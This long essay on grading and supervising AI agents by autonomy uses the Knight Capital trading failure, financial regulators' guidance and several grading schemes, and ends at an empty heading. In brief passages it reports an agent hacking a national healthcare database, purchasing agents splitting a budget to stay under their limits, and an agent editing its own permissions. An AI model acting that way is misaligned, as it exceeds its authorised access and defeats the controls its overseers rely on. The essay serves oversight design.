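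An inspector can check fairly easily whether a limit exists and blocks orders, but deciding whether the limit is appropriate takes judgement, because the US rule asks for controls that are "reasonably designed" and the EU wants to stop orders of "uncommonly large" size. A $10 billion limit on a small broker would block any larger order but would be too high to protect anyone. FINRA's *Market Access* describes brokers that set inappropriate thresholds, relied on vendors' controls without understanding how they worked, let a trading venue set their thresholds, or weren't sure what their thresholds were.

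### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault in SMARS, its order-routing algorithm. This account follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the markets without human approval, but it did not choose which shares to buy. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100, and then it was supposed to stop. The router was therefore authorized to trade only up to the quantity the customer had ordered. Nothing outside the router enforced that limit, so it was able to trade far more.

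Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was full. The move broke that stopping mechanism, and Knight didn't retest the old code. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers for a programme starting on 1 August at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one server, and nobody checked the installation.

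When orders carrying the flag reached that server, they activated the old code, which did not detect that the customers' orders had been filled and kept sending more. From 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in some stocks and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in others.

Knight had limits, but they didn't stop these orders. It checked orders before they reached SMARS but not as they left. Its price cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main risk monitor depended on people watching it, but it gave no alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

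Senior staff saw the positions building when the market opened. They had no procedure for when to disconnect the router, so technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. That left the old code on those servers too, and more orders activated it.

The table lists the controls that might have helped, by when each could first have worked.

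| Time | Control | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A new test of Power Peg after Knight moved the counter | Shown that the old code no longer stopped when an order was full |
| From 27 July 2012 | A second technician checking each server | Found the missed server before the programme started |
| From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August | Staff acting on automatic error emails, of which Knight's system sent 97 before trading began | Given Knight almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before the market opened at 9:30 |
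| The first surplus order | A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | Blocked the surplus orders almost at once |
| When the firm's exposure reached its threshold | A capital threshold connected to the router | Stopped further orders automatically |
| When staff saw the positions | A clear instruction to disconnect | Ended the trading as fast as someone could carry it out |

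People had little time to react. By a rough calculation, Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, reaching $6.65 billion after 45 minutes. At that rate the account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Even an alert that met the EU's later five-second standard would have arrived after Knight had acquired some $12 million of positions, and someone would still have had to read it. An automatic stop at $100 million would have taken effect in about 40 seconds and, if losses grew in line with positions, limited Knight's loss to about $7 million.

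A second technician would have been the cheapest fix, but only for this mistake. The capital threshold would have worked whatever the cause, which is a good reason to put it first. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for correcting that system without checking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

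Rule 15c3-5 was in force throughout. Knight's compliance department had led an assessment that found the firm compliant, largely by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. The assessment didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Any rule that relies on firms to assess themselves, including the EU's, has this weakness, and an internal audit helps only if the auditors look for missing controls. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013), a small fraction of its trading loss.

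SMARS had the same authority on 31 July, when it worked, as on 1 August, when it failed, so supervisors could not have identified the danger from its level of autonomy.

### AI agents that trade, advise or pay

Supervisors have so far extended this approach to AI agents. FINRA applies its ordinary rules to them, including Rule 3110, which requires each broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" among the risks. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions, but leaves those decisions to the firms.

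FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that the suggested practices include narrow access to systems, detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. Like the interlock on the vent valve, the last restriction is stricter than requiring approval, because the agent can draft an order but a person or another system has to place it.

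This is hard to reconcile with some of the agents brokers are exploring. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, the FINRA executive who co-leads its work on generative AI, describes six types of agent. One type analyses markets, devises trading strategies and carries out the trades, with "varying levels of human oversight". Such an agent needs access to a trading system. Since FINRA's practices are suggestions, a broker could presumably still use one if its limits satisfied Rule 15c3-5 and its supervision satisfied Rule 3110. Ruppert sorts the agents by the work they do and doesn't define the levels of oversight.

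FINRA's clearest example of approval by a person depends on the product being sold, regardless of who or what prepared the order. According to Almazora, the new report highlights the practice of having a principal, a senior supervisor at a broker, approve every customer's purchase of certain private credit products. Private credit consists of loans made outside the banks, and investors can find it hard to value or sell. An order prepared by an agent would need the same approval as one prepared by a junior employee.

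The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. For an agent that trades, these include controls inherited from the EU. The FCA handbook's copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* keeps the EU's requirement for real-time monitoring by the trader in charge. For an agent that deals with clients, the duties depend on whether the firm is offering advice or managing the client's money. As with a human adviser, the client must approve each purchase in an advised service but not in a discretionary one, where the firm manages the money.

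Singapore has gone further in writing guidance for AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026 and that the requirements for oversight and risk management take effect a year later. The guidelines cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents. Hogan Lovells reported that the draft made boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing the risks. The draft also asked institutions to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they relied on it. Autonomy bears on reliance, so it affects the rating but does not determine it.

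MAS describes its approach as principles-based. Its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, said this would help institutions apply the practices proportionately as AI changes, according to Fintech News Singapore. The guidelines therefore leave institutions considerable room to decide which actions need human involvement.

An industry white paper developed under an MAS initiative addresses that decision more directly. It proposes Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which Rahmat Lim & Partners summarises in *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. SAFR sets out how an institution authorises an agent's actions, what triggers human oversight, and what the institution records at each decision. It therefore applies to individual actions, so one agent could act alone on some and need a person for others. For example, an agent managing a portfolio might replace one government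 bond with a similar one by itself but have to ask before buying anything the client has never held. Institutions don't have to adopt the proposal.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, proposed 12 practices for using AI responsibly. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's advice on oversight. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the FSB defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. The practices are a reference for boards and senior managers, and the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says they are not meant as an international standard or a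 prescriptive approach.

Knight's 45-minute failure supports the FSB's doubts about human review, but it is a better argument for fixed limits than for AI monitors. A cap on the firm's exposure would have stopped SMARS even if nobody understood what had gone wrong. An AI monitor has to recognise a problem before it can respond, and it may miss the same problems as the agent it monitors, a risk shared by the oversight systems EASA has proposed. AI monitors are most useful where a simple cap is not enough.

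Neither FINRA's reports nor the trading rules use a numbered scale of autonomy, and both MAS and the FSB leave institutions to fit their controls to the risk. General schemes for grading AI agents exist, but these supervisors haven't tied their duties to one. This seems sensible for trading, because most of the harm an algorithm can do to a market shows up in prices, quantities and positions, which software can check before an order is sent to the market.

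Advice is harder to control with limits on price or order size. Suppose an agent recommends the same risky fund to a thousand retired clients, and each puts in 5,000 euros. Every purchase is small and every client has approved, so such limits would not stop any of them. To find the error, someone has to compare the fund with the clients' circumstances. FINRA lists this kind of problem among its risks, noting that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge that specialised work requires.

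The older distinction between services also assumes that a client who gives an instruction has made the decision. But a client may now use their own AI agent to choose investments and send the orders to an execution-only broker. The broker treats the orders as the client's decisions and, for simple products, doesn't have to check whether they suit the client. If the agent's maker isn't regulated as an adviser or portfolio manager, nobody else has to check either.

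## How are AI agents graded?

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that receives a goal, works out the steps and carries them out by operating other software. A chatbot can answer a question about unpaid invoices, whereas an agent can open the accounts, match each invoice to an order and pay the supplier. The agent acts through "tools", connections that let the model search the web, run code, change a database or send a payment. The owner can let the agent use these tools freely or make it ask first.

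Researchers, an oil company, a think tank, the World Economic Forum and the government of Singapore have published schemes for grading or authorising agents, none of which is law.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. The user is the person or agent that makes the initial request. Each level is named after the user's role. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out. The model and tools are the same at every level.

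| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user does the research | Directs all the work; the agent acts only when the user calls it or approves a suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any time |
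| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking which topics to pursue and whether its sources are reliable | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Does the research, asking only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format | Answers these requests, and can list in advance the actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report alone, working around any obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

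The role names can mislead, because an "approver" approves less than an "operator" does. At Level 1, the agent needs the operator's consent for every action it suggests. At Level 4, it needs the approver's consent only for certain actions and does the rest without asking. Two Level 4 agents can therefore differ widely, if one user asks to approve every payment and another asks to approve none. Feng and colleagues also leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action that isn't on the user's list. If the agent doesn't recognise one, it won't ask the user to approve it.

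An agent's level of autonomy doesn't indicate how much it can affect. An agent that only has a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one that can use a whole computer may ask before each step. The calculator agent is more autonomous but can do much less damage. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

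### A certificate and a test

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. A developer that later gave the agent a tool for editing databases would have to renew the certificate.

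Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents, because a team made up entirely of Level 1 agents, for instance, would just wait for instructions. The certificate would also give buyers more than the maker's own claim, which is all that SAE's driving levels offer.

The certifying body would need a way to measure autonomy. Ordinary benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent completes, and reading its code reveals little about how it interacts with a user. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest an "assisted evaluation", which looks for the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed. The agent first works alone. If it scores below a set threshold, the testers repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives feedback, and so on down the levels. Testers can save time by starting at the level they expect.

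Suppose an agent has to process 100 invoices and the passing score is 90. The results below are invented.

| Round | Help from the user | Invoices processed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 70 |
| 2 | Approves or rejects actions | 84 |
| 3 | Also answers questions and gives feedback | 93 |

The agent passes in the third round, so it is at Level 3. The same agent would be at Level 4 with a passing score of 80 and at Level 5 with a passing score of 70.

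The test also fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, but their test gives a lower level to an agent that needs more help. The invoice agent gets Level 3 because it makes mistakes when working alone, yet it could still pay all 100 invoices without asking anyone, 30 of them wrongly. An agent designed to wait for approval would also fail the first round, because it would not proceed alone. A regulator couldn't tell the two agents apart from their scores, but could from a log of when each one stopped to ask. A regulator that wanted to cap an agent's independence should therefore rely mainly on the log.

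### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grade AI agents on two scales, one for what an agent can do and the other for what it is allowed to do. They designed the scales for reviews of AI projects at ExxonMobil, where they work. They compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

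| Number | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the agent may do | Person's part at this A level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Carry out a bounded task when a person calls it | "Hands on": do the work by calling the agent |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice only | "Instructions on": ask, decide and act |
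| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Carry out a series of steps under supervision | "Eyes on": supervise |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, including by irreversible actions | "Mind on": set the goal and limits, and deal with exceptions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Make and carry out decisions within a policy | "Mind off": set the policy |

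Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets its maximum level of permission. A C4 agent, for example, can have at most A4 permission. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether the agent's actions can be reversed, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level of permission. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

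One of ExxonMobil's deployed systems repairs gaps in the sensor data the company collects while drilling. A coordinating agent receives requests and passes them to four specialised agents, each of which normally works through three or four steps. Each specialised agent is at C3 on its own, but Zheng and colleagues put the combined system at C4 because it can turn a request to "find and fix data gaps" into a chain of detection, diagnosis and repair.

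The highest level the system could run at is therefore A4, where it could start repair jobs without approval. A bad job could corrupt data that other systems depend on or waste a lot of computing power, and the company wasn't prepared to accept that risk. The company chose A3, where a person monitors the results, approves consequential repairs and can reverse them. This supervision is practical because staff can check the output against reliable records. The company could also run the system at A2 without reassessing its capability. At that level, the system would recommend repairs for staff to carry out.

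The case for A3 depends heavily on being able to undo a repair. But Zheng and colleagues also list silent losses of data quality among the risks, and someone has to notice an error before they can undo it. The checks against reliable records therefore matter at least as much as the ability to undo.

ExxonMobil's other example is an agent that helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but runs at A2, so it only advises. The company keeps it at A2 because a wrong choice of equipment size can't be undone once the equipment is in the well, and because interpreting the reports often takes engineering judgement.

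An agent loses the right to act when it moves up from A1, where it may carry out a small task on request, to A2, where it may only advise. In the review, if the engineers' assistant were too risky at A2, the next level down would oddly allow it to carry out small tasks. Zheng and colleagues probably have simple tools in mind at A1, and the scope of the agent's work does grow at A2. Even so, the loss of this right is a problem for anyone who hopes to define levels by action rights alone.

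A3 requires an agent's actions to have human approval, be reversible or come with some other way to limit the damage. A coding agent that saves its changes to a version-control system can qualify without asking for approval, because a programmer can restore the earlier version. An agent that sends commands to a chemical plant can't qualify on the basis of reversibility.

### Levels for deciding who pays

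*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) grades AI agents on five levels to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. It was published by interface, a European think tank, in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute. An agent's level depends on how general its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools. Under the proposal, liability moves from the user towards the developer as the user loses control.

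Suppose an agent orders 500 office chairs when the user wanted 50. At Level 1 or 2, where the user closely oversees a narrow task, the user would be largely liable. At Level 5, where the agent acts with little human involvement, the developer would bear more of the liability. Liability at Level 3 is unclear. Soder and colleagues' summary groups it with Level 4, where responsibility begins to shift to the developer, but their later rule of thumb groups it with Levels 1 and 2, where the user is "in charge".

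Soder and colleagues borrow the phrase "user-in-charge" from the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, but they use it in nearly the opposite sense. In the Act, it means someone who is largely immune from blame while the car drives itself. They note that the comparison is also limited because agents have no equivalent of the Act's authorisation system. They conclude that users must therefore take more care when choosing an agent, and developers must provide clear information about its abilities and safety.

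They want the user to keep some liability even at Level 5, because people might otherwise deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. They also hope that heavier liability at Level 5 would encourage developers to add controls, such as approval for financial transactions, that keep their agents at Level 3 or 4. This could work, but developers could also add an approval button mainly to keep the liability with the user. Koopman has made a similar complaint about cars sold as Level 2.

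### A written authorization for each deployment

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the deployer writes for each use of an agent. An agent that works in two departments therefore needs two profiles. The profile doesn't give the agent a single level of autonomy. The table shows the profile's seven sections, with invented entries for an agent that pays invoices.

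| Section | Example entry |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Pays existing suppliers; does not negotiate contracts |
| B. Operating context | Accounts department in Germany, using supplier and bank data |
| C. Authority and consequential events | May match invoices to orders; needs approval to pay more than 5,000 euros; may not change a supplier's bank details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The payment system rejects larger payments unless a manager has approved them |
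| E. Evidence and promotion gates | Results on past invoices, and the score needed before the limit can rise |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and changes | Log of payments, errors and software updates |
| G. Sign-offs and review | Names of the people accountable, and the date of the next review |

Sections C and D separate permission from enforcement. If the deployer writes "no payments above 5,000 euros without approval" in section C, they must also build a control that the agent can't bypass in normal operation. Before the agent goes live, the deployer must test it in conditions like those of real use, start monitoring it and get approval from both the person responsible for the deployment and the person responsible for its risk.

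The World Economic Forum also has a rule for agents that call other agents. The called agent may do only what both agents' profiles allow. If an agent with a 1,000-euro payment limit calls one with a 5,000-euro limit, the second agent can pay no more than 1,000 euros for that request. Without this rule, an agent could get around its own limit by calling an agent with a higher one.

### Singapore's framework

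Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and described it as guidance (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed the framework. IMDA released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and updated it on 5 June. This version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

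IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", meaning its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. It describes four degrees of human involvement: a person may approve every action, significant steps, only critical steps, or nothing, in which case they might audit the work later. IMDA cites Feng and colleagues but has no equivalent of their consultant level.

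The words "significant" and "critical" are open to interpretation, but IMDA's examples are clearer. Any payment is a significant step, and a payment above a preset amount is a critical one. An inspector could check either rule by giving the agent a small invoice and seeing whether it asks for approval.

IMDA recommends that deployers:

- give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and no permissions that the person authorising it lacks
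- require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions
- test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it
- tell users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for
- check that human approval remains effective, since reviewers can tire or trust the agent too much

IMDA also suggests that a system refuse an action by default if the approval process fails, for example because no supervisor can be reached. This default suits payments, which can usually wait, better than it suits an agent that has to stop a cyberattack.

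Deployers should prefer access controls to written instructions, because an agent may not follow its instructions. IMDA gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow.

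Singapore may strengthen its rules. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported on 7 October that a senior minister of state had told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations cover agents and that the government was reviewing how to adapt them. Members of Parliament had asked about this after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. A week later, IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accredited firms might be able to run the kind of test that Feng and colleagues want for their certificates.

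The table compares what the five schemes ask of a company that deploys an agent.

| Scheme | What the deployer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Nothing directly; the developer would apply for the certificate | Research proposal |
| Zheng and colleagues | Assess capability and risk, then keep the agent within its permitted level | Framework for ExxonMobil's internal reviews |
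| Soder and colleagues | Take reasonable care in choosing and overseeing the agent | Proposal for courts and lawmakers |
| World Economic Forum | Complete a profile, name the people accountable and obtain their approval | Voluntary |
| IMDA | Limit, test and monitor the agent, and require approval for important actions | Government guidance |

Deployers must still obey the laws that apply to their work. For example, the World Economic Forum says a profile can help document compliance with the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Soder and colleagues expect existing liability law to apply to agents too, though it isn't yet clear how courts will interpret it.

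### How much independence companies give their agents

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, published figures on its IT help desk as a case study in IMDA's framework. An agent reads every internal request. Before introducing the agent, Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

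| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the employee who made it, without an engineer |
| 30% | Failed software connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The agent therefore works on 90 per cent of requests but can complete only 60 per cent without an engineer. These figures come from one company and don't account for how risky each request is. The 10 per cent that Dayos keeps from the agent could easily account for most of the possible damage. The case study also doesn't give the number of requests or the agent's error rate, so the figures show how much independence Dayos allows but not how well the arrangement works.

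Dayos calls the 60 per cent "fully automated", although the employee who made the request has to confirm the agent's proposal. That is a reasonable check on a password reset, because the employee knows whether they can log in again, but a weak one on an access request, because the employee wants the access. The agent also judges each request's urgency and complexity. If it mistakes a security change for a routine access request, it may act alone on a change that Dayos didn't intend it to handle. A reviewer samples the routine cases every two weeks, which may be too late if someone has already used the access.

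Other companies also restrict their agents. Zheng and colleagues expect most real-world agents to operate between A1 and A3, and both of their deployed examples are permitted to operate one level below their capability. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, has five levels of agency for its agents. It is building software to enforce its rules while the agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place.

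An agent can also become more independent without anyone changing its level. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but by default needs approval to edit them or run commands. IMDA reports that approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. Suppose an engineer permanently approves 20 commands in the first week, and the agent runs them 500 times in the second. The setting still requires approval for commands, but the engineer may see no approval requests that second week unless the agent tries a new command or Tencent's monitoring flags one as suspicious.

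## Can the boundary between levels rest on action rights alone?

An inspector can look up which commands CodeBuddy may run without approval, because its permissions are settings in a program. Whether a car is at SAE Level 2 or Level 4 is harder to establish, because the answer depends on what the maker intended. Levels might therefore be easier to assign if they depended only on action rights, rather than on the system's capability or its maker's intentions.

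### The rule and its checks

Under such a rule, an assessor lists the system's action classes, such as "pay an existing supplier" or "change a supplier's bank details". For each class, the assessor records the strongest of the table's seven rights that the system holds. The system's level is the strongest right it holds over any consequential class, meaning one in which a mistake could do serious harm.

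| Right | What the system may do | What happens if the person is absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing in this class | Nothing |
| Read | See the relevant information | Nothing |
| Propose | Prepare the action for a person to carry out | The proposal waits |
| Act by consent | Carry out the action once a person approves | The request waits |
| Act by exception | Carry out the action unless a person stops it in time | The action happens when the veto period ends |
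| Act and report | Carry out the action and tell a person afterwards | The action happens at once |
| Delegate | Hand the action to another system | The other system may carry it out |

The most direct check is for an assessor to give a test copy of the system a task, arrange for nobody to respond, and see whether it acts anyway. It should act under exception or any stronger right, but not under consent or any weaker one. The assessor has to wait longer than the veto period, because a system that gives staff 24 hours to object will appear to be waiting for consent until that time has passed.

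The permission settings distinguish "propose" from "act by consent", which the trial can't do because nothing happens in either case. A system that may only propose payments has no credential for releasing one, while a system that acts by consent has the credential but must get approval through a prompt before using it. Logs help distinguish the stronger rights. Under action by exception the notice comes before the action, and under act and report it comes after. For delegation, the log must also show which system carried out the action, so each system needs its own identity.

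The checks may disagree. If the settings require consent but the payment goes out during the trial, the assessor should go by the trial.

### Similar ladders

The closest published ladder is in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026), which defines six levels by the rights a system uses without a human involved at the moment of action. The book divides an agent's authority into data access, inference rights (what it may work out about a person), tool rights and action rights (what kinds of effect it may have, and up to what value).

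| Level | Kind of system | Rights used without a human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt and response | Data access and inference |
| 2 | Retrieval | Data access and inference |
| 3 | Tool use | The same, plus tool rights |
| 4 | Single agent | The same, plus action rights |
| 5 | Multi-agent system | The same, plus delegation |
| 6 | Swarm | The same as level 5 |

Action rights alone divide the six levels into only four groups, because levels 1 and 2 carry the same rights and differ in the kind of system, as do levels 5 and 6. The ladder also does not separate systems that act unless someone objects from systems that act and then report. An agent that gives staff an hour to object to a payment and an agent that pays at once would presumably both be at level 4.

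*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, has five levels of authorised behaviour: assist, recommend, act with approval, act alone within bounds, and "high-authority" autonomy. An inspector could test the boundary between acting with approval and acting alone by leaving a request unanswered to see whether the agent acts anyway. The boundary below the top level is less clear because it depends on whether the agent's tasks are "broader".

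A trial without the supervisor still gives the system a task. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, proposes a test that removes the task as well. The scale scores a system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as memory and goal formation, once while it is working for a user and once while it is idle. To score above 3 when idle, the system must pass the Idle-Gap Test by acting from its own internal state, without a user prompt, scheduled event or outside event to trigger it.

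Presgraves scored six systems. The three that carry out tasks, including Claude Code, averaged 2.3 to 2.4 while working and 0.6 to 1.9 while idle, and while idle they acted only on a schedule. Only Airi, a companion program, passed the test. Presgraves developed Airi, was the only person to score it, and scored the other five provisionally, mainly from public documents. Airi's result also depends on treating its internal timer as a source of computing time rather than a schedule. A rater who disagreed would cap the affected scores at 2, so raters must still judge what counts as a trigger.

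The test also measures something that matters less for supervision. A program that pays suppliers at nine every morning without approval would fail it, because a schedule starts the work. The company would still want to know that money leaves the account before anyone arrives. If starting work unprompted is itself a concern, the rule can treat "begin a new task" as another action class.

### A payments agent

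Suppose a company has an agent that reads bank balances, drafts payments and releases those of up to 5,000 euros on its own. It reports each payment after releasing it. Finance staff release the larger ones.

| Action class | Consequential? | Strongest right |
|---|---|---|
| View balances and invoices | No, in this company's view | Read |
| Pay a supplier up to 5,000 euros | Yes | Act and report |
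| Pay a supplier more than 5,000 euros | Yes | Propose |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | None |
| Have another agent make a payment | Yes | None |

The agent's level is "act and report", the highest right it holds over a consequential class. To confirm this, the assessor could give invoices for 4,900 and 7,000 euros to a test copy of the agent on a day when no staff respond. The copy should pay the smaller invoice and leave the larger payment as a draft.

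That level is correct, but it doesn't show how much money is at risk. If the agent makes forty payments of 4,900 euros in a day, it moves 196,000 euros without exceeding its rights. This could happen if a fault makes the agent pay the same invoice repeatedly, or if a fraudster learns the limit and sends invoices just below it.

With a daily cap of 20,000 euros, the agent could make four payments of 4,900 euros, or 19,600 in total, but the fifth would need approval. The cap would reduce the possible daily loss from such payments by 90 per cent without changing the agent's level, so the assessor has to record the limits as part of the right: "pay existing suppliers up to 5,000 euros each and 20,000 euros a day". A program outside the agent should enforce the cap, as with the limits on trading algorithms.

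Even with the cap, the agent could pay out 98,000 euros over five working days, so the company may want a monthly limit too. A second agent with its own cap would double the exposure. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a case in which two purchasing agents learn to split a budget so that neither reaches its limit, and they recommend checking the total across all the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that authorisation depends on what happened to earlier requests as well as on shared limits. If the bank's system stops responding halfway through a payment, that payment should count towards the cap unless the bank confirms that it wasn't made.

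### The case for action rights

The main advantage of relying on action rights alone is that other people can repeat the assessment. Two inspectors who run the same trial on the payments agent should see the same payment go out, and neither has to judge the agent's intelligence or its maker's plans. The company can also keep the record up to date, since changing a right means changing a setting.

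Software can enforce action rights as well as record them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage computing clusters, in which every action passes through a gateway outside the agent. The agent may read data anywhere and change things freely in the development environment. In production, changes need approval and the gateway blocks deletions. Each approval expires and covers only one tool with one exact set of inputs, so the agent can't reuse it for a different action.

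Teams often cannot enforce a rule as precisely as they write it. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams that use AI agents, warns that few of the products these agents connect to can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. Gmail, for example, has a send-only permission, but its broader permissions combine sending with reading. The guide recommends lowering the recorded right to one the team can enforce, with a manual check if necessary.

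Rights also stay the same when the model improves. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a better model can receive a higher level without any new permissions. The same can happen in the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose. Under the action-rights rule, the payments agent would keep its level after a model upgrade.

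This stability has a drawback, because a right can stay the same after it stops being sensible. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its owner tested and approved for certain market conditions. A severe disruption can undermine the reasons for letting it trade alone, even though the agent and its permissions haven't changed. A new model may also use an old permission in ways nobody considered. Someone therefore still has to decide whether a system should do what its level permits.

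### Choosing the action classes

An owner who chooses the classes can influence the level. If the payments agent's owner lists "routine bookkeeping" as one class and calls it inconsequential, the assessment omits the payments.

*Security Autonomy Matrix* reduces this freedom by using five fixed classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. Write and delete are the difficult pair to tell apart. To do so, the assessor lists every change the action makes and asks whether the AI could undo each one in the same system, using the authority it already has and without a saved copy. If it could undo them all, the action is a write, and otherwise it is a delete.

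The guide's classifications are sometimes surprising. Cutting an infected computer off from the network is a write, because the AI can reconnect it. Stopping a running program is a delete, because whatever it held in memory is lost even if it restarts. Quarantining a file is also a delete, because recovering it requires the saved copy. Under the guide, having a backup doesn't change the class, since the backup might be missing when someone needs it.

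Fixed classes can still be too broad. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents that help scientists run computing workflows. An agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason is that the agent's own configuration is there, and an unapproved edit could change what the agent has permission to do. A single class for file edits would cover both cases, even though an agent that can edit its own permissions can acquire any right on the list. "Change its own permissions" should therefore be a separate class, and the right should almost always be "none".

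The best fix is for a regulator or industry body to publish the classes for each kind of work and require consent for any action that isn't on the list. The same body could also stop owners from splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, as EASA does by making applicants classify high-level tasks. Someone still has to judge which classes are consequential, and a 5,000-euro mistake that is trivial for a large manufacturer could close a small charity. But the body can make that judgement once, in public, before any owner has a system to defend.

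### Harmless rights that combine

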